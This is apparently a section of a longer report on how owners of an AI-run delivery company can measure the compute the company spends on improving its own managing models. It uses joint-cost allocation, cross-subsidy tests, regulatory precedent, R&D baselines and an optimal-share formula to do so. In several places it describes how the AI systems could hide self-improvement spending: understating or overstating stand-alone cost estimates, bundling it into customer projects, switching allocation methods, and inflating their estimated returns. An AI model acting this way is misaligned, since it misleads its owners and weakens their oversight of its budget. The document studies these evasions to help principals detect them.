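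In *How to Treat the Costs of Shared Voice and Video Networks*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1996) used "joint" more narrowly, for products that come in fixed proportions, such as cotton and cottonseed. Neither of those has a separate cost. When a company can vary the proportions, each product has a separate cost, which is the amount the company would save by not making it. The delivery company could train a model only for planning routes or only for management, so its training run is a joint cost in the broad sense but not in Kahn's.

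### Why the textbook methods fail without a sales price

Accounting textbooks, including one from Iowa State University, teach three main ways to divide a joint cost: by physical units, by sales value at the split-off point, and by net realizable value.

Dividing a shared cost by physical units means splitting it in proportion to the number of units of each product. In an exam question in *Process Costing* (2012), from the accountants' professional body ACCA, a process costs $192,000 and yields 2,500 units of one product and 3,000 of another, so the first product would bear about $87,000. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a unit of output is a token. If the planner generates 90 percent of the model's tokens and the managing models generate 10 percent, the managing models would bear only $1 million of the run's cost. But a decision to lease a warehouse may take fewer tokens than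 an hour of route planning, and the managing models could lower their share further by making the planner wordier.

Sales value at the split-off point is the price each product would sell for without further work. Another delivery firm might pay for the planner, but nobody buys the managing models, because they exist to operate this company. With a sales value of zero, they would be assigned none of the run's cost, and the narrow share would fall to 10 percent.

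Net realizable value is the final sales value minus the cost of the work after the split-off point. Suppose the planner needs $8 million of fine-tuning and would then sell for $20 million, while the managing models need $1 million of further work and have no sales value. Their net realizable values are $12 million and −$1 million. Applied literally, the formula assigns the managing models a cost of about −$0.9 million.

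The company could invent an internal price for the managing models, but the AI systems would probably be the ones inventing it.

Treating all training as a cost of serving customers would avoid having to divide the cost. SiliconANGLE's *The $100B question* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic report profit both with and without training costs, and argues that training is a cost of goods sold. That is reasonable for a company that sells its models, but at the delivery company it would remove the whole training run from the self-improvement share, including the part that never reaches a customer.

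### Thomas's objection to all allocation

The accounting theorist Arthur Thomas thought the difficulty went much deeper than a missing price. According to the summary of his two monographs in *Financial Cost Allocations* (Callen, 1977), he concluded that financial cost allocations are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact could confirm or refute them. When several inputs interact to produce a result, an accountant cannot determine from any observation how much each contributed. On this view, an accountant who assigns $2 million of the training run to the managing models is no more wrong than one who assigns $6 million.

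Callen replied with an example of two projects that cost $1,000 and $500 separately but $1,484 together. He split the $16 saving equally, so the projects were charged $992 and $492. He argued that this is the only valid method if accountants accept three axioms. A project that interacts with nothing else should bear only its own costs. If two projects don't interact with each other, their combined charge should be the sum of their separate charges. And projects with the same costs and revenues should bear the same charge.

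Callen's axioms don't quite answer Thomas, who wanted a fact that could prove an allocation wrong. Accountants could agree to the axioms, but someone who rejects one has made no factual mistake. Grinyer and Kouhy, in *Matching and incorrigibility*, still describe the problem as unresolved.

An allocation can serve a stated purpose without being accurate. In *Cost Allocation*, edited by Young (1985), Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg cite a survey of 123 large diversified firms, more than 80 percent of which divided the costs of central management and services among their divisions. A rough allocation is good enough for the purpose these firms gave most often, which was to remind managers that the costs exist and that the divisions' earnings have to cover them.

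The owners of the delivery company want to notice when self-improvement spending grows, and they want that growth to be hard to hide. This rules out methods that the AI systems can easily manipulate, such as counting tokens, but it doesn't single out one correct figure. Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how far an amount can vary with the choice of method. Principals can ask for this range even if no true figure exists.

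### A lower and an upper bound

If any method is allowed, the share assigned to the managing models could be anything from nothing to the whole $10 million, a range too wide to be useful. Economists narrow it using a product's stand-alone cost, which is what it would cost to make by itself, and its incremental cost, which is what it adds to the cost of making everything else.

Suppose a run for the planner alone would cost $7 million and a run for the managing models alone would cost $8 million. Together they cost $10 million instead of $15 million, because much of what a model learns helps with both. Adding the managing models to a planner-only run therefore costs $3 million. If $x$ is their part of the run, in millions of dollars, then

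$$10 - 7 \le x \le 8$$

The managing models' share of the run is at least $3 million, because the owners should not pay more for the planner than the $7 million it would have cost alone. By the same reasoning, their share is at most $8 million, which is what the managing models would have cost alone. Counting only this share instead of the whole $10 million run reduces the narrow count from $20 million to between $13 million and $18 million, which is 13 to 18 percent of the budget, or 19 to 26 percent of compute.

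The lower bound is the $3 million that the managing models added to the owners' bill. The company would have paid $8 million to buy the same improvement separately, so the upper bound is the better guide to how much capability the AI systems gained.

The two costs are also the basis of the standard test for cross-subsidy, in which one product's customers pay part of the cost of another. The Australian competition regulator (ACCC) gives a short version in *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*. A service receives a subsidy if its revenue is below its incremental cost, and provides one if its revenue is above its stand-alone cost. Gerald Faulhaber, who defined the term in a 1975 article, complained in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005) that people often misapply that article's tests.

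Managing models earn no revenue, so principals would compare the cost that the company assigns to them. If the company divides costs by token count and assigns $1 million to the managing models, it assigns $9 million to the planner, $2 million more than the planner would have cost alone. The company would then be recording $2 million of self-improvement spending as a cost of deliveries.

Young shows that the two tests are equivalent when the parts add up to the full cost. When the parts don't add up to it, the tests can give different results, and *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* notes that applying them to the Postal Service takes more care when it fails to break even.

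### The Shapley value

Owners who want to follow a trend may prefer a single figure. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, gives one. Imagine adding the planner and the managing models to the run one at a time, in random order, and charging each whatever it adds to the cost. If the managing models come first, they add $8 million. If they come second, they add $3 million. The average is

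$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 7) = 5.5$$

so they bear $5.5 million. The planner bears the average of $7 million and $2 million, which is $4.5 million, and the two parts add up to $10 million.

| How the company divides the run | Managing models' part | Narrow share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sales value at the split-off point | $0 | 10% |
| Tokens generated | $1m | 11% |
| Incremental cost (lower bound) | $3m | 13% |
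| In proportion to stand-alone costs | $5.3m | 15.3% |
| Shapley value | $5.5m | 15.5% |
| Stand-alone cost (upper bound) | $8m | 18% |
| No division | $10m | 20% |

The Shapley value and division in proportion to stand-alone costs give nearly the same result here. Choosing between them matters much less than ruling out the first two methods, whose results fall below the lower bound.

*Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) compares the Shapley value with five other ways of dividing a shared electricity cost among consumers. The Shapley value becomes harder to use as the number of benefits grows, because someone has to estimate the cost of every combination. That means three estimates for two benefits and more than a thousand for ten.

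In an early practical case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency, had to divide the cost of its dams in the 1930s among navigation, flood control and electric power. According to the data in Young's book, the full system cost about $413 million. A system without navigation would have cost $367 million, and one for navigation alone would have cost $164 million. Navigation's share therefore lay between about $45 million and $164 million, and its Shapley value is $118 million. The agency said it had relied on judgment rather than a formula.

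With three or more benefits, principals should also test the combined charges for groups of benefits. Young changes the example so that the full system costs $515 million. Under the Shapley value, navigation and power are then charged a combined $380.1 million, although a system for just those two would have cost $378.8 million. Each charge passes the test separately, but their total is $1.3 million too high.

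### Costs that nobody actually paid

The bounds depend on the cost of two training runs that never happened, and the AI systems know more about those costs than the owners do. If $P$ is the cost of the planner alone and $M$ is the cost of the managing models alone, in millions of dollars, the Shapley value for the managing models is

$$\frac{10 + M - P}{2}$$

The AI systems can lower this figure by overstating $P$ or understating $M$. If they report $9 million for the planner and $6 million for the managing models, the range becomes $1 million to $6 million, and the Shapley value drops from $5.5 million to $3.5 million.

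Companies with human managers have the same problem. Biddle and Steinberg warn that managers may misreport estimates that the firm will use to set their charges. Elsewhere in Young's book, Theodore Groves considers a service that all of a firm's divisions share, such as computing facilities. He proves that no method of dividing its full cost among the divisions can also give them a reason to report honestly how much of the service they want.

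The owners should therefore get the estimates from somebody else. A vendor could bid for the planner, which would give a real price for $P$. An outside engineer could estimate $M$ from smaller runs. That estimate would probably be less accurate, because nobody sells a model trained to manage this company.

The estimates also have to include running costs. Kahn criticized a calculation of the cost of adding video to telephone networks because it counted the investment in new cables but ignored the savings on maintenance. In his example, if those savings are worth 40 percent of the investment, adding video costs only the other 60 percent. For the delivery company, including running costs could raise the estimate instead. A model trained only to plan routes might be smaller and cheaper to run. If it would cut the quarterly cost of external inference from $40 million to $38 million, the owners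 are paying $2 million a quarter for a larger model than the planner needs. This raises the incremental cost of the managing models from $3 million to $5 million.

Some training runs may be very close to Kahn's cotton. If the company could get a good planner only by training a generally capable model, a planner-only run would cost the full $10 million. The managing models would then add no cost, so the lower bound would be zero. If a run for the managing models alone would also cost $10 million, the upper bound would be the full $10 million, and the bounds would not narrow the estimate at all. This could well be true of large pre-training runs, since their main product is general ability.

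### Hiding self-improvement inside something customers want

An organization that wants to hide self-improvement spending can exploit these economies by bundling that spending with product work. Suppose the delivery company redesigns its $6 million of experiments so that, at no extra cost, they also improve the arrival times it predicts for customers. Improving the predictions separately would have cost $5 million, so the lower bound on the experiments' self-improvement part falls from $6 million to $1 million. The lower bound on the narrow share falls from 13 to 8 percent of the budget, even though the AI systems still learn as much about building better models.

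The upper bound stays at 18 percent because bundling doesn't change what the experiments would have cost alone, which makes it the better figure for detecting drift. A growing gap between the bounds is also worth investigating, though it can have an innocent explanation, since bundling saves money and a well-run company would do it too.

A customer product that is better than customers need is harder to spot. Suppose a $2 million run would give customers all the route planning they want, but the company specifies a planner that needs a $7 million run. The reported lower bound is still $3 million. It should be $8 million, based on the planner customers wanted. That equals the upper bound, so the owners saved nothing by bundling. Principals can guard against this by writing, or at least approving, the planner's specification before the run starts.

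An organization could also change its method for dividing shared costs. In the table, switching from stand-alone cost to tokens lowers the narrow share from 18 to 11 percent without any change in spending. Biddle and Steinberg report that when researchers in the 1960s recalculated the accounts of six diversified firms, the choice of method significantly changed the divisions' measured performance and even their ranking. Outsiders couldn't detect such a switch at Anthropic, which doesn't disclose its method.

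### How telephone regulators divided shared networks

Telephone regulators similarly worried that a company with a monopoly on local calls might build a network that also carried an unregulated service, such as video, and recover the cost from telephone customers who had no alternative. At the delivery company, the commissioned deliveries correspond to the telephone service, and self-improvement corresponds to the unregulated service.

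The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone companies, set out steps for dividing costs between a company's regulated and unregulated businesses in its *Allocation of costs* rule (2020 edition). The company first assigns costs directly to one business or the other wherever it can. It groups similar remaining costs into categories and divides each category according to what caused the costs. If it can't find the cause, it uses a link to another category whose cause it knows. If it can't find a link either, it uses a general allocator, which divides the costs in the same ratio as all the expenses the company has already assigned.

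The general allocator would assign too little of the training run's cost to self-improvement. The delivery company can assign $78 million directly to customers (external inference, vehicles and staff, and fine-tuning) and $10 million to self-improvement (experiments and internal agents). The allocator would therefore assign about 11 percent of the run's cost, or $1.1 million, to self-improvement, well below the $3 million lower bound.

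The FCC's rule for shared equipment is a better guide. A company had to forecast use over three years and divide the investment according to the year in which the unregulated business's share of use was highest. This kept it from building a network for a future video business and charging most of it to telephone customers while video was still small. Under a similar rule, if the managing models use 10 percent of the new model's chip-hours this year but the organization expects 30 percent in two years, it would assign 30 percent of the new model's cost to its own systems now.

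Regulators also used fixed percentages. From 1986, they assigned a flat 25 percent of the cost of ordinary subscriber lines to interstate service, according to the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR). If more than 10 percent of the traffic on a private line was interstate, they counted the line's whole cost as interstate. A similar threshold would count the entire $10 million training run as self-improvement, since even the lower bound is 30 percent of its cost. That would overstate the share, but it would remove most of the incentive to bundle. Principals who already distrust the organization's estimates might reasonably prefer such a threshold.

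Large telephone companies also had to file a manual explaining their method. The manual had to describe each unregulated activity, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule.

Kahn wanted the FCC to abandon these allocations. He argued that "cost" has meaning only in terms of causation, so charging a service more than its incremental cost is a political decision about who should pay. He expected competing experts to argue endlessly over the estimates. His rule treated telephone service as already there and charged video only for the costs it added, so that companies would keep the full benefit of investing in new networks. Under this rule, the delivery company's figure would be $3 million.

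Berg and Weisman also recommend using incremental cost to detect cross-subsidy, and would rather estimate it roughly than calculate the wrong measure precisely. For principals, though, incremental cost is only part of what they need. Kahn wanted to encourage investment, while principals want to know how much capability their AI systems are acquiring, and work that adds little cost to a customer project may add a great deal of capability.

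The FCC eventually stopped requiring most of this. In 2008 it exempted the large companies, whose prices it was by then capping directly. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026) confirmed the repeal of two related reporting rules, under which nobody had filed a report for nearly two decades. California's regulator objected that the reports helped it judge how companies divided their costs, but the FCC replied that states could collect the data themselves. A price cap protects customers from paying for a company's other projects, but it doesn't show what those projects are. An AI-run organization's principals would therefore still need to know how its costs are divided.

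### Publish both bounds and keep the method fixed

For each joint training run, the organization should report the total cost, the two stand-alone estimates and who made them. It should publish the self-improvement share as a range. The delivery company would report 13 to 18 percent of the budget for this quarter, with the Shapley figure of 15.5 percent for anyone who needs a single number. If it can't support its estimate of what the planner would have cost alone, it should count the whole run as self-improvement, as with any other undocumented spending on models.

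Principals should choose the method before the quarter begins and keep it the same. If they later find a better one, the organization should recalculate earlier quarters and publish the old and new figures side by side for at least a year.

If the method stays fixed, principals can detect a change even when the ranges overlap. Suppose the next training run costs $12 million, the planner alone would still cost $7 million, and the managing models alone would now cost $11 million. If the company cuts other customer spending to keep its budget at $100 million, the narrow share is 15 to 21 percent. This range overlaps with the previous 13 to 18 percent, but both bounds have risen. The owners can then ask why the company wants to spend more on improving the models that manage it.

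## Research spending in other industries as a baseline

The delivery company's owners know that self-improvement takes 13 to 18 percent of its budget. To judge whether that is a lot, they need a baseline of what a comparable organization spends when its managers are serving its owners. The most plentiful figures are for research spending by industry.

### Sales or value added

Research and development (R&D) intensity is R&D spending divided by output, which is usually measured as either sales or value added (sales minus what a firm pays other firms for goods and services).

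In oil refining, research spending is a much smaller share of sales than of value added. *OECD Taxonomy of Economic Activities Based on R&D Intensity* (Galindo-Rueda and Verger, 2016) puts the industry's purchased inputs at 87 percent of its output, because refineries buy so much crude oil. A refinery that sells $100 of fuel therefore adds only about $13 of value. If it spends 16 cents on research, that is 0.16 percent of sales but 1.2 percent of value added.

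Galindo-Rueda and Verger prefer value added, partly because industries differ so much in how many materials they buy. They also note that value added changes when a firm outsources work, which is a serious weakness for measuring an AI-run organization. Suppose the delivery company's sales equal its $100 million budget. It spends $20 million on wages and pays the rest to other firms, including $70 million for rented chips, so its value added is only $20 million. Its narrow count of $20 million is then 20 percent of sales and 100 percent of value added. (This is the undivided count, because a research survey would not divide the training run between the planner and the managing models.) If the company owned its chips, most of their cost would be depreciation, which gross value added includes, and the narrow count might fall to around 25 percent of value added.

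Replacing employees with rented AI would also raise research spending as a share of value added, even if the amount spent on research stayed the same. Principals should therefore measure research spending as a share of sales.

### From 1 percent of sales to more than 100 percent

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, publishes most of the figures below. Its *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* covers companies with at least ten US employees that performed or funded at least $50,000 of research. The figure for cars comes from NCSES's *Domestic net sales, R&D, and R&D-to-sales ratio*, and the figure for tiny biotechnology firms comes from its *Domestic sales and domestic R&D performed by the company*. The last two rows come from *2024 R&D Intensity (%)* (2025) by Schonfeld & Associates,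 a commercial data seller.

| Industry | Research as a share of sales | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology research firms with 1–4 employees | 105% | 2023 |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 25.8% | 2023 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 17.8% | 2023 |
| Software publishers | 14.6% | 2023 |
| All industries | 5.1% | 2023 |
| Cars and car parts | 3.5% | 2022 |
| Transport, communications and utilities | 1.5% | 2024 |
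| Retail | 1.3% | 2024 |

A biotechnology firm can spend more on research than it earns because investors pay for the work before the firm has a product to sell. NCSES groups these firms by size rather than age, but a firm with four employees and few sales is probably young.

Industries rank differently by total worldwide research spending. The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies that invest most in research, which together spent about €1.45 trillion in 2024. Software accounted for 24.9 percent of this, computing and communications hardware for 22.0 percent, health for 19.9 percent and cars for 13.6 percent. These shares depend on an industry's size as well as its research intensity, so a large industry can rank high even if it spends only a few percent of its sales on research.

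The baseline for delivery companies, which the delivery company's owners would want most, is also the least certain. Schonfeld & Associates combine carriers with telephone and power companies, and count only companies that spend on research. Galindo-Rueda and Verger used national statistics for all of transport and storage in 2011, and found that research spending was 0.03 percent of output. The delivery company's 20 percent is 13 times the first baseline and more than 600 times the second. Commercial averages can also change sharply from year to year. In wholesale trade, the ratio was 0.4 percent in Schonfeld & Associates' *2023 R&D To Sales Ratios by Industry Sector* and 2.3 percent a year later.

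### The OECD's five groups

Galindo-Rueda and Verger sorted industries into five groups by research spending as a share of value added, using data from 27 OECD countries, Singapore and Taiwan:

| Group | Research as a share of value added | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 24–32% | Aircraft, software publishing, pharmaceuticals, computers and electronics |
| Medium-high | 6–19% | Weapons, cars, chemicals, IT services |
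| Medium | 1.9–3.6% | Plastics, ships, basic metals |
| Medium-low | 0.6–1.8% | Textiles, telecommunications, food, mining |
| Low | Below 0.4% | Finance, retail, construction, transport |

The averages hide large differences between countries. Software publishing is in the high group at 28.9 percent, but the median country's figure is 8.2 percent. The United States, where the industry's intensity was 35 percent, produced 77 percent of its value added in the sample.

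The grouping measures the research that an industry performs, which may be much less than the research it benefits from. As Galindo-Rueda and Verger point out, many firms succeed by adopting technology developed by others. A carrier that buys excellent route-planning software may report no research, while the delivery company, which trains its own planner, reports a great deal. An earlier OECD classification added an estimate of the research behind the equipment and supplies that each industry bought, but the data to repeat this were not available.

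The grouping leaves out public administration, education and health because governments and universities do most of the research in those fields. An AI-run benefits ministry would therefore have no industry figure to compare itself with.

### Carriers, AI developers or the company's own past

The delivery company's research spending, at 20 percent of sales, looks extreme compared with other carriers' but modest compared with AI developers'. Anthropic, for example, spent about 36 percent of its revenue on research compute in the first half of 2026.

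AI developers do similar model work, but they are the wrong comparison because they sell their models. This is also the comparison AI systems would have most reason to suggest if they wanted a larger budget. Official statistics could also encourage it, because NCSES assigns a company to an industry based on the line of business that accounts for most of its research, if the company reports one. A carrier whose research was nearly all in software might therefore be listed among software firms, where 20 percent is unremarkable.

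Other carriers are a more useful baseline because they show how much research a firm needs to deliver parcels. But most of the gap between their research spending and the delivery company's may exist because the company builds software that the carriers buy. Before drawing conclusions from the gap, the owners should add the carriers' software payments to the carriers' research spending.

The company's own past is the best comparison for detecting a change, since its customers and bookkeeping stay roughly the same. The comparison needs a fixed starting point, because a rise of one percentage point a quarter doesn't look alarming in any single quarter but takes the share from 20 to 28 percent in two years. The starting point should also come from before the AI systems controlled the budget, or the owners may treat an inflated level as normal.

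If the delivery company starts selling route-planning software to other firms, its research intensity will rise even if each part of the business spends the same proportion on research as before. When the European Commission compares economies, it separates differences due to the mix of industries from differences in how much firms within each industry spend. The owners could likewise calculate the share separately for deliveries and software.

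### Testing the argument from an industry average

Suppose the owners nevertheless treat the distance from an industry average as evidence of drift. They are then relying on four claims:

1. An organization that serves its principals spends close to its industry's average on research.
2. Self-improvement spending is the same kind of spending as the research in that average.
3. The average doesn't itself reflect drift.
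4. This organization spends far more than the average.

An organization can serve its owners faithfully and still spend far more than average on research. US companies with 10 to 249 employees that do research spend 11 percent of their sales on it, compared with about 5 percent at larger companies. Software publishers with fewer than ten employees spend 35 percent, but that isn't a reason to think their managers have betrayed their owners.

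Growth also affects the ratio of research spending to sales, because it changes sales faster than research spending. Between 2021 and 2022, research spending by US car and parts makers rose by about a quarter, but the industry's recorded sales rose by half, so the ratio fell from the 4.2 percent in NCSES's 2021 figures to 3.5 percent. Where possible, owners should compare an organization with firms of similar age and growth.

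Even an average from perfectly comparable firms would show only how much they spend on research, not how much principals should want an AI-run organization to spend. Human managers may spend too little because research lowers this year's profit, or too much because they enjoy it, and the firms' owners may not have noticed.

The claim that self-improvement is the same kind of spending as ordinary research is even weaker, because the delivery company's general training run improves the systems that set its budget. A drug company that spends 17.8 percent of its sales on research gets new drugs, not more capable executives. Industrial research includes some work on a firm's own processes, but the usual statistics don't separate it. According to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, US transport and warehousing firms spent $12.3 billion of their own money on R&D in 2023.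 Development made up 96 percent of that, which could mean new parcel lockers or better software for dispatchers.

Finally, the industry average may itself be affected by the drift it is supposed to detect. Suppose there are ten carriers of equal size, nine of which spend 1.5 percent of sales on research while the AI-run delivery company spends 20 percent. If four of the others become AI-run and also spend 20 percent, the industry average rises to almost 11 percent. The delivery company, which spent 13 times as much as an ordinary carrier, now spends less than twice the average, even though its own spending hasn't changed. If all five AI-run carriers use models from the same vendor, and those models share a fault, the baseline will include the drift that the owners are looking for.

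Research intensity can change quickly. In semiconductors, it rose from 20.4 percent in 2021 to 25.8 percent in 2023. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, partly because, according to NCSES, some companies stopped reporting spending that didn't meet the official definition of research.

Principals could use the same group of human-run firms as the baseline each year and update only their figures. That would work for a few years, but eventually too few human-run firms might remain, and those that did might be unusual. Freezing the figures at a particular year avoids that problem, but even faithful organizations may have good reason to spend more as AI becomes more useful. A frozen baseline is still worth keeping if principals treat a growing gap between it and an organization's spending as something to explain rather than as proof of drift.

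So the argument supports only a much weaker conclusion. An organization whose research spending is far above its industry's average should explain why, but its age, growth or choice to build rather than buy could account for the whole difference.

### Spending on management and tools

A better comparison is the share of total costs that human-run organizations spend on improving their own management and tools. This would include new internal software, staff training and redesigning how the organization works. It would exclude managers' salaries and the cost of keeping existing software running, which correspond to running an AI model rather than improving it.

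Suppose a human-run carrier with costs of $100 million a quarter spends $2 million on new internal software, $1 million on training and $1 million on reorganizing its depots. Together these make up 4 percent of its costs. The comparable figure for the delivery company is its self-improvement share of 13 to 18 percent, which is three to four and a half times as high. That gap is still large, but it is much smaller than the gap between the delivery company's share and what carriers spend on research.

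Some of the remaining gap exists only because different parties pay for training. Schools, universities and previous employers paid most of the cost of training the human-run carrier's dispatchers and managers, while the delivery company pays for much of its models' training itself. A company that rents its models is a fairer comparison, since its vendor has already paid for most of the training.

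Published data on this kind of spending are patchy. The OECD has grouped 36 industries by how digital they are, based partly on their investment in computer equipment and software and their purchases of computing goods and services. The data cover 2001 to 2015, before the current generation of AI, and don't distinguish tools for management from tools for production.

The European Commission's *A Thriving Innovative Europe* (2024) attributes 18 percent of growth in EU labour productivity to organizational capital (roughly, the value of how firms organize their work), 8 percent to training, 4 percent to software and 4 percent to research. These are estimated contributions to growth rather than shares of cost, so the owners can't use them as a baseline. But they suggest that a baseline built only on research leaves out much of what firms do to improve themselves.

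The most useful data for the delivery company may be in its own old accounts. If people once ran the company, those accounts should show what it spent on training dispatchers and replacing its planning software. The owners approved those budgets when they could still question the managers who proposed them, so the figures are better evidence of what the owners wanted than any industry average.

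## What level of self-improvement spending is justified

The delivery company's old budgets show what its owners once accepted, and industry averages show what other firms spend, but neither shows what the owners should accept now. A level of self-improvement spending can be justified because the principals authorized it, because it pays off in commissioned output, or because its risks to other people are acceptable. Each of these can hold without the other two:

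- Authorized only: the owners approve a $10 million training run. The new model plans routes no better than the old one, but it is good at breaking into other firms' computers, and the company guards it badly.
- Worthwhile only: without asking, the AI systems spend $1 million on a planner that saves time by sending vans fast through residential streets. Deliveries improve, and the residents bear the danger.
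- Acceptable to others only: without asking, the AI systems spend $2 million teaching a model to sort old invoices that nobody will read again. This endangers nobody and delivers no parcels.

Authorization is the easiest to check, since the owners know what they approved, but it may not last. thezvi describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. People who buy the shares have in a sense accepted that plan. But thezvi expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share, so the buyers could not later vote to reduce this spending.

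### The share that produces the most output

Whether spending pays off is a question about returns. Suppose the value of the delivery company's output depends on $T$, the compute it spends on improving its models, and $I$, the compute it spends on running them for customers:

$$V = T^a \times I^b$$

The exponent $a$ measures how strongly output responds to improvement. Doubling $T$ raises the value of deliveries by 23 percent if $a$ is 0.3 and by 11 percent if $a$ is 0.15.

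When total compute is fixed, every dollar for improvement comes out of serving customers. The company should keep moving dollars until the last one adds as much in one use as it would in the other, which means $aV/T = bV/I$. Rearranging gives the best improvement share:

$$\frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$, the best share is 30 percent, or $21 million of the company's $70 million compute budget. If $a$ halves to 0.15, the best share falls to about 18 percent, or $12.4 million.

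The company's broad count is $30 million, or 43 percent of compute. The broad count is the right one here because fine-tuning also improves the planner. With $b$ at 0.7, that level would be best only if $a$ were about 0.53, meaning that doubling improvement compute would raise the value of deliveries by 44 percent. The owners can ask the AI systems whether they expect a gain that large.

Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ affects the share. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many* that doubling an AI developer's compute more than doubles its output, because one trained model can run as many copies. In the formula, that means $a + b$ is greater than 1. This may be a reason to buy more compute in total, but not to spend a larger share of it on training.

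### Horizon, obsolescence and the option to rent

The formula assumes that the company buys and uses an improvement in the same period. But under the stopping test, spending counts as self-improvement because this quarter's deliveries don't need it, so $a$ and the best share are both close to zero over a single quarter. The return comes later, and its size depends on how far ahead the owners look and how long a better model stays useful.

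Let $d$ be the rate at which past improvements become obsolete each year, and $r$ the rate at which the owners discount the future, including any chance that they will close the business. For a company that operates steadily for many years, the best share becomes

$$\frac{a}{a + b\,(1 + r/d)}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.7$, this gives:

| | Slow obsolescence ($d$ = 10%) | Fast obsolescence ($d$ = 40%) |
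|---|---|---|
| Patient owners ($r$ = 10%) | 18% | 26% |
| Impatient owners ($r$ = 50%) | 7% | 16% |

A longer horizon raises the best share toward 30 percent. Faster obsolescence also raises it, because the company has to keep replacing the improvements it loses. In the top row, the fast-obsolescence company spends a larger share but has only about a third as much useful improvement at any time. However, fast obsolescence is a reason to skip a single upgrade shortly before a contract ends.

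*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a company selling AI loses nearly 30 percent of its economic value a year if it doesn't improve its own AI when the best models improve by 10 percent. The estimate comes from a model calibrated with chosen parameters rather than from observed firms. It is probably too high for a carrier, because a route planner works as well as before when someone builds a better one, though competition might still make the carrier upgrade.

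Renting a vendor's model can reduce the best share to almost nothing. Suppose the vendor's model costs 10 percent more to run than the company's own. The company could spend its whole $70 million on running it, which would buy as much inference as $63.6 million spent on running its own model. If it trained its own model, it would have only $49 million for inference. Renting would therefore produce more output even if the vendor's model were only as good as one the company could train for $11.4 million a quarter. A vendor that spreads its training costs over many customers can probably offer a much better model than that.

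However, the 10 percent premium might not last. In an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that an AI company's margin depends on how good the alternative is. A carrier that shuts down its own model work loses one of its alternatives, so it may be worth keeping some of that work, on a small scale, to help in bargaining.

### Research on dividing compute between training and inference

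AI researchers arrived at the same formula by asking how to reach a given level of performance with as little compute as possible. In 2023, Epoch AI published an analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson of ways to trade compute between training and inference. For example, a developer can train a small model for longer so that it needs less compute to run, or let a model attempt a problem many times. As a rule of thumb, each technique cut one kind of compute by about a factor of ten and increased the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

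*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Ege Erdil, Epoch AI, 2024) applied this to budgets. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it trained ten times as much, it could cut inference tenfold and reach the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. When training and inference trade off evenly like this, $a$ equals $b$, and an equal split uses the least compute. One side should exceed the other tenfold only if $a$ and $b$ differ tenfold, and Erdil saw no evidence that they do.

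He noted that the result assumes perfect foresight about demand, and that it fails if developers can no longer substitute one kind of compute for the other. The result also leaves out experiments. Final training runs took only 10 to 23 percent of research compute at the three developers for which estimates exist. If such a developer used as much compute for final runs as for inference, research as a whole would take 81 to 91 percent of its compute. If experiments count as training, so that the equal split is between all research and inference, research would take 50 percent.

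Later forecasts show the same ambiguity. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, includes the tradeoff between training and inference. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), GATE assigns 90 percent of compute to training in 2024 and 2025, far from the figures in another forecast, perhaps because GATE counts experiments as training. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which does include experiments, was about 71 percent.

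A second line of work covers how heavy use should change the training of a single model. The 2022 Chinchilla rule is a way to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes that cost. In one of its examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects customers to use 2 trillion tokens. The developer can save 17 percent of its total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. It has to estimate demand before training, because it can't change the model's size afterwards.

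Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models and found that models kept improving with longer training. But their formula, when fitted only to models trained on ordinary amounts of data, overestimated how much further data would help. An organization that estimates $a$ from its past spending and then proposes to spend much more could likewise overestimate what the extra spending would add.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the analysis to models that attempt each problem many times. Their formulas, fitted to 106 models, predicted that much smaller models trained on much more data would do better than models built by the Chinchilla rule. They then trained such models and found that they did, though all of them had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) uses a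 simplified mathematical model to derive a more general rule that a developer should spend on training until its marginal gain matches that of inference. If training also makes each later attempt more productive, the developer should train more than this rule suggests until that effect levels off.

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei used spending half on training as a stylized figure. He said that returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so a developer should spend a substantial fraction on it, "not like 5%, not 95%". With logarithmic returns, $a$ falls as spending grows, so an estimate made at a smaller budget will be too high for a larger one. Amodei added that demand determines the actual split. A developer buys its chips in advance, and if customers want less than it expected, the spare chips go to research, which can raise the share without anyone deciding to.

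### When the organization estimates its own return

Those researchers measured returns on models they had no stake in. In an AI-run organization, the AI systems that would receive the upgrade also estimate $a$. Suppose the true value is 0.15 but they report 0.3. The company then spends 70 percent more on improvement, $21 million a quarter instead of $12.4 million. The owners lose only about 3 percent of the value of their deliveries, because output changes little when the share is close to the best one. A quiet month or the loss of one large customer could easily hide a drop of that size.

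Promises about the distant future are even harder to refute. A 1 percent chance of a $10 billion gain has an expected value of $100 million, which is the company's whole quarterly budget. The AI systems can justify any level of spending by promising a large enough gain, and the owners won't learn for years whether the promise was reasonable.

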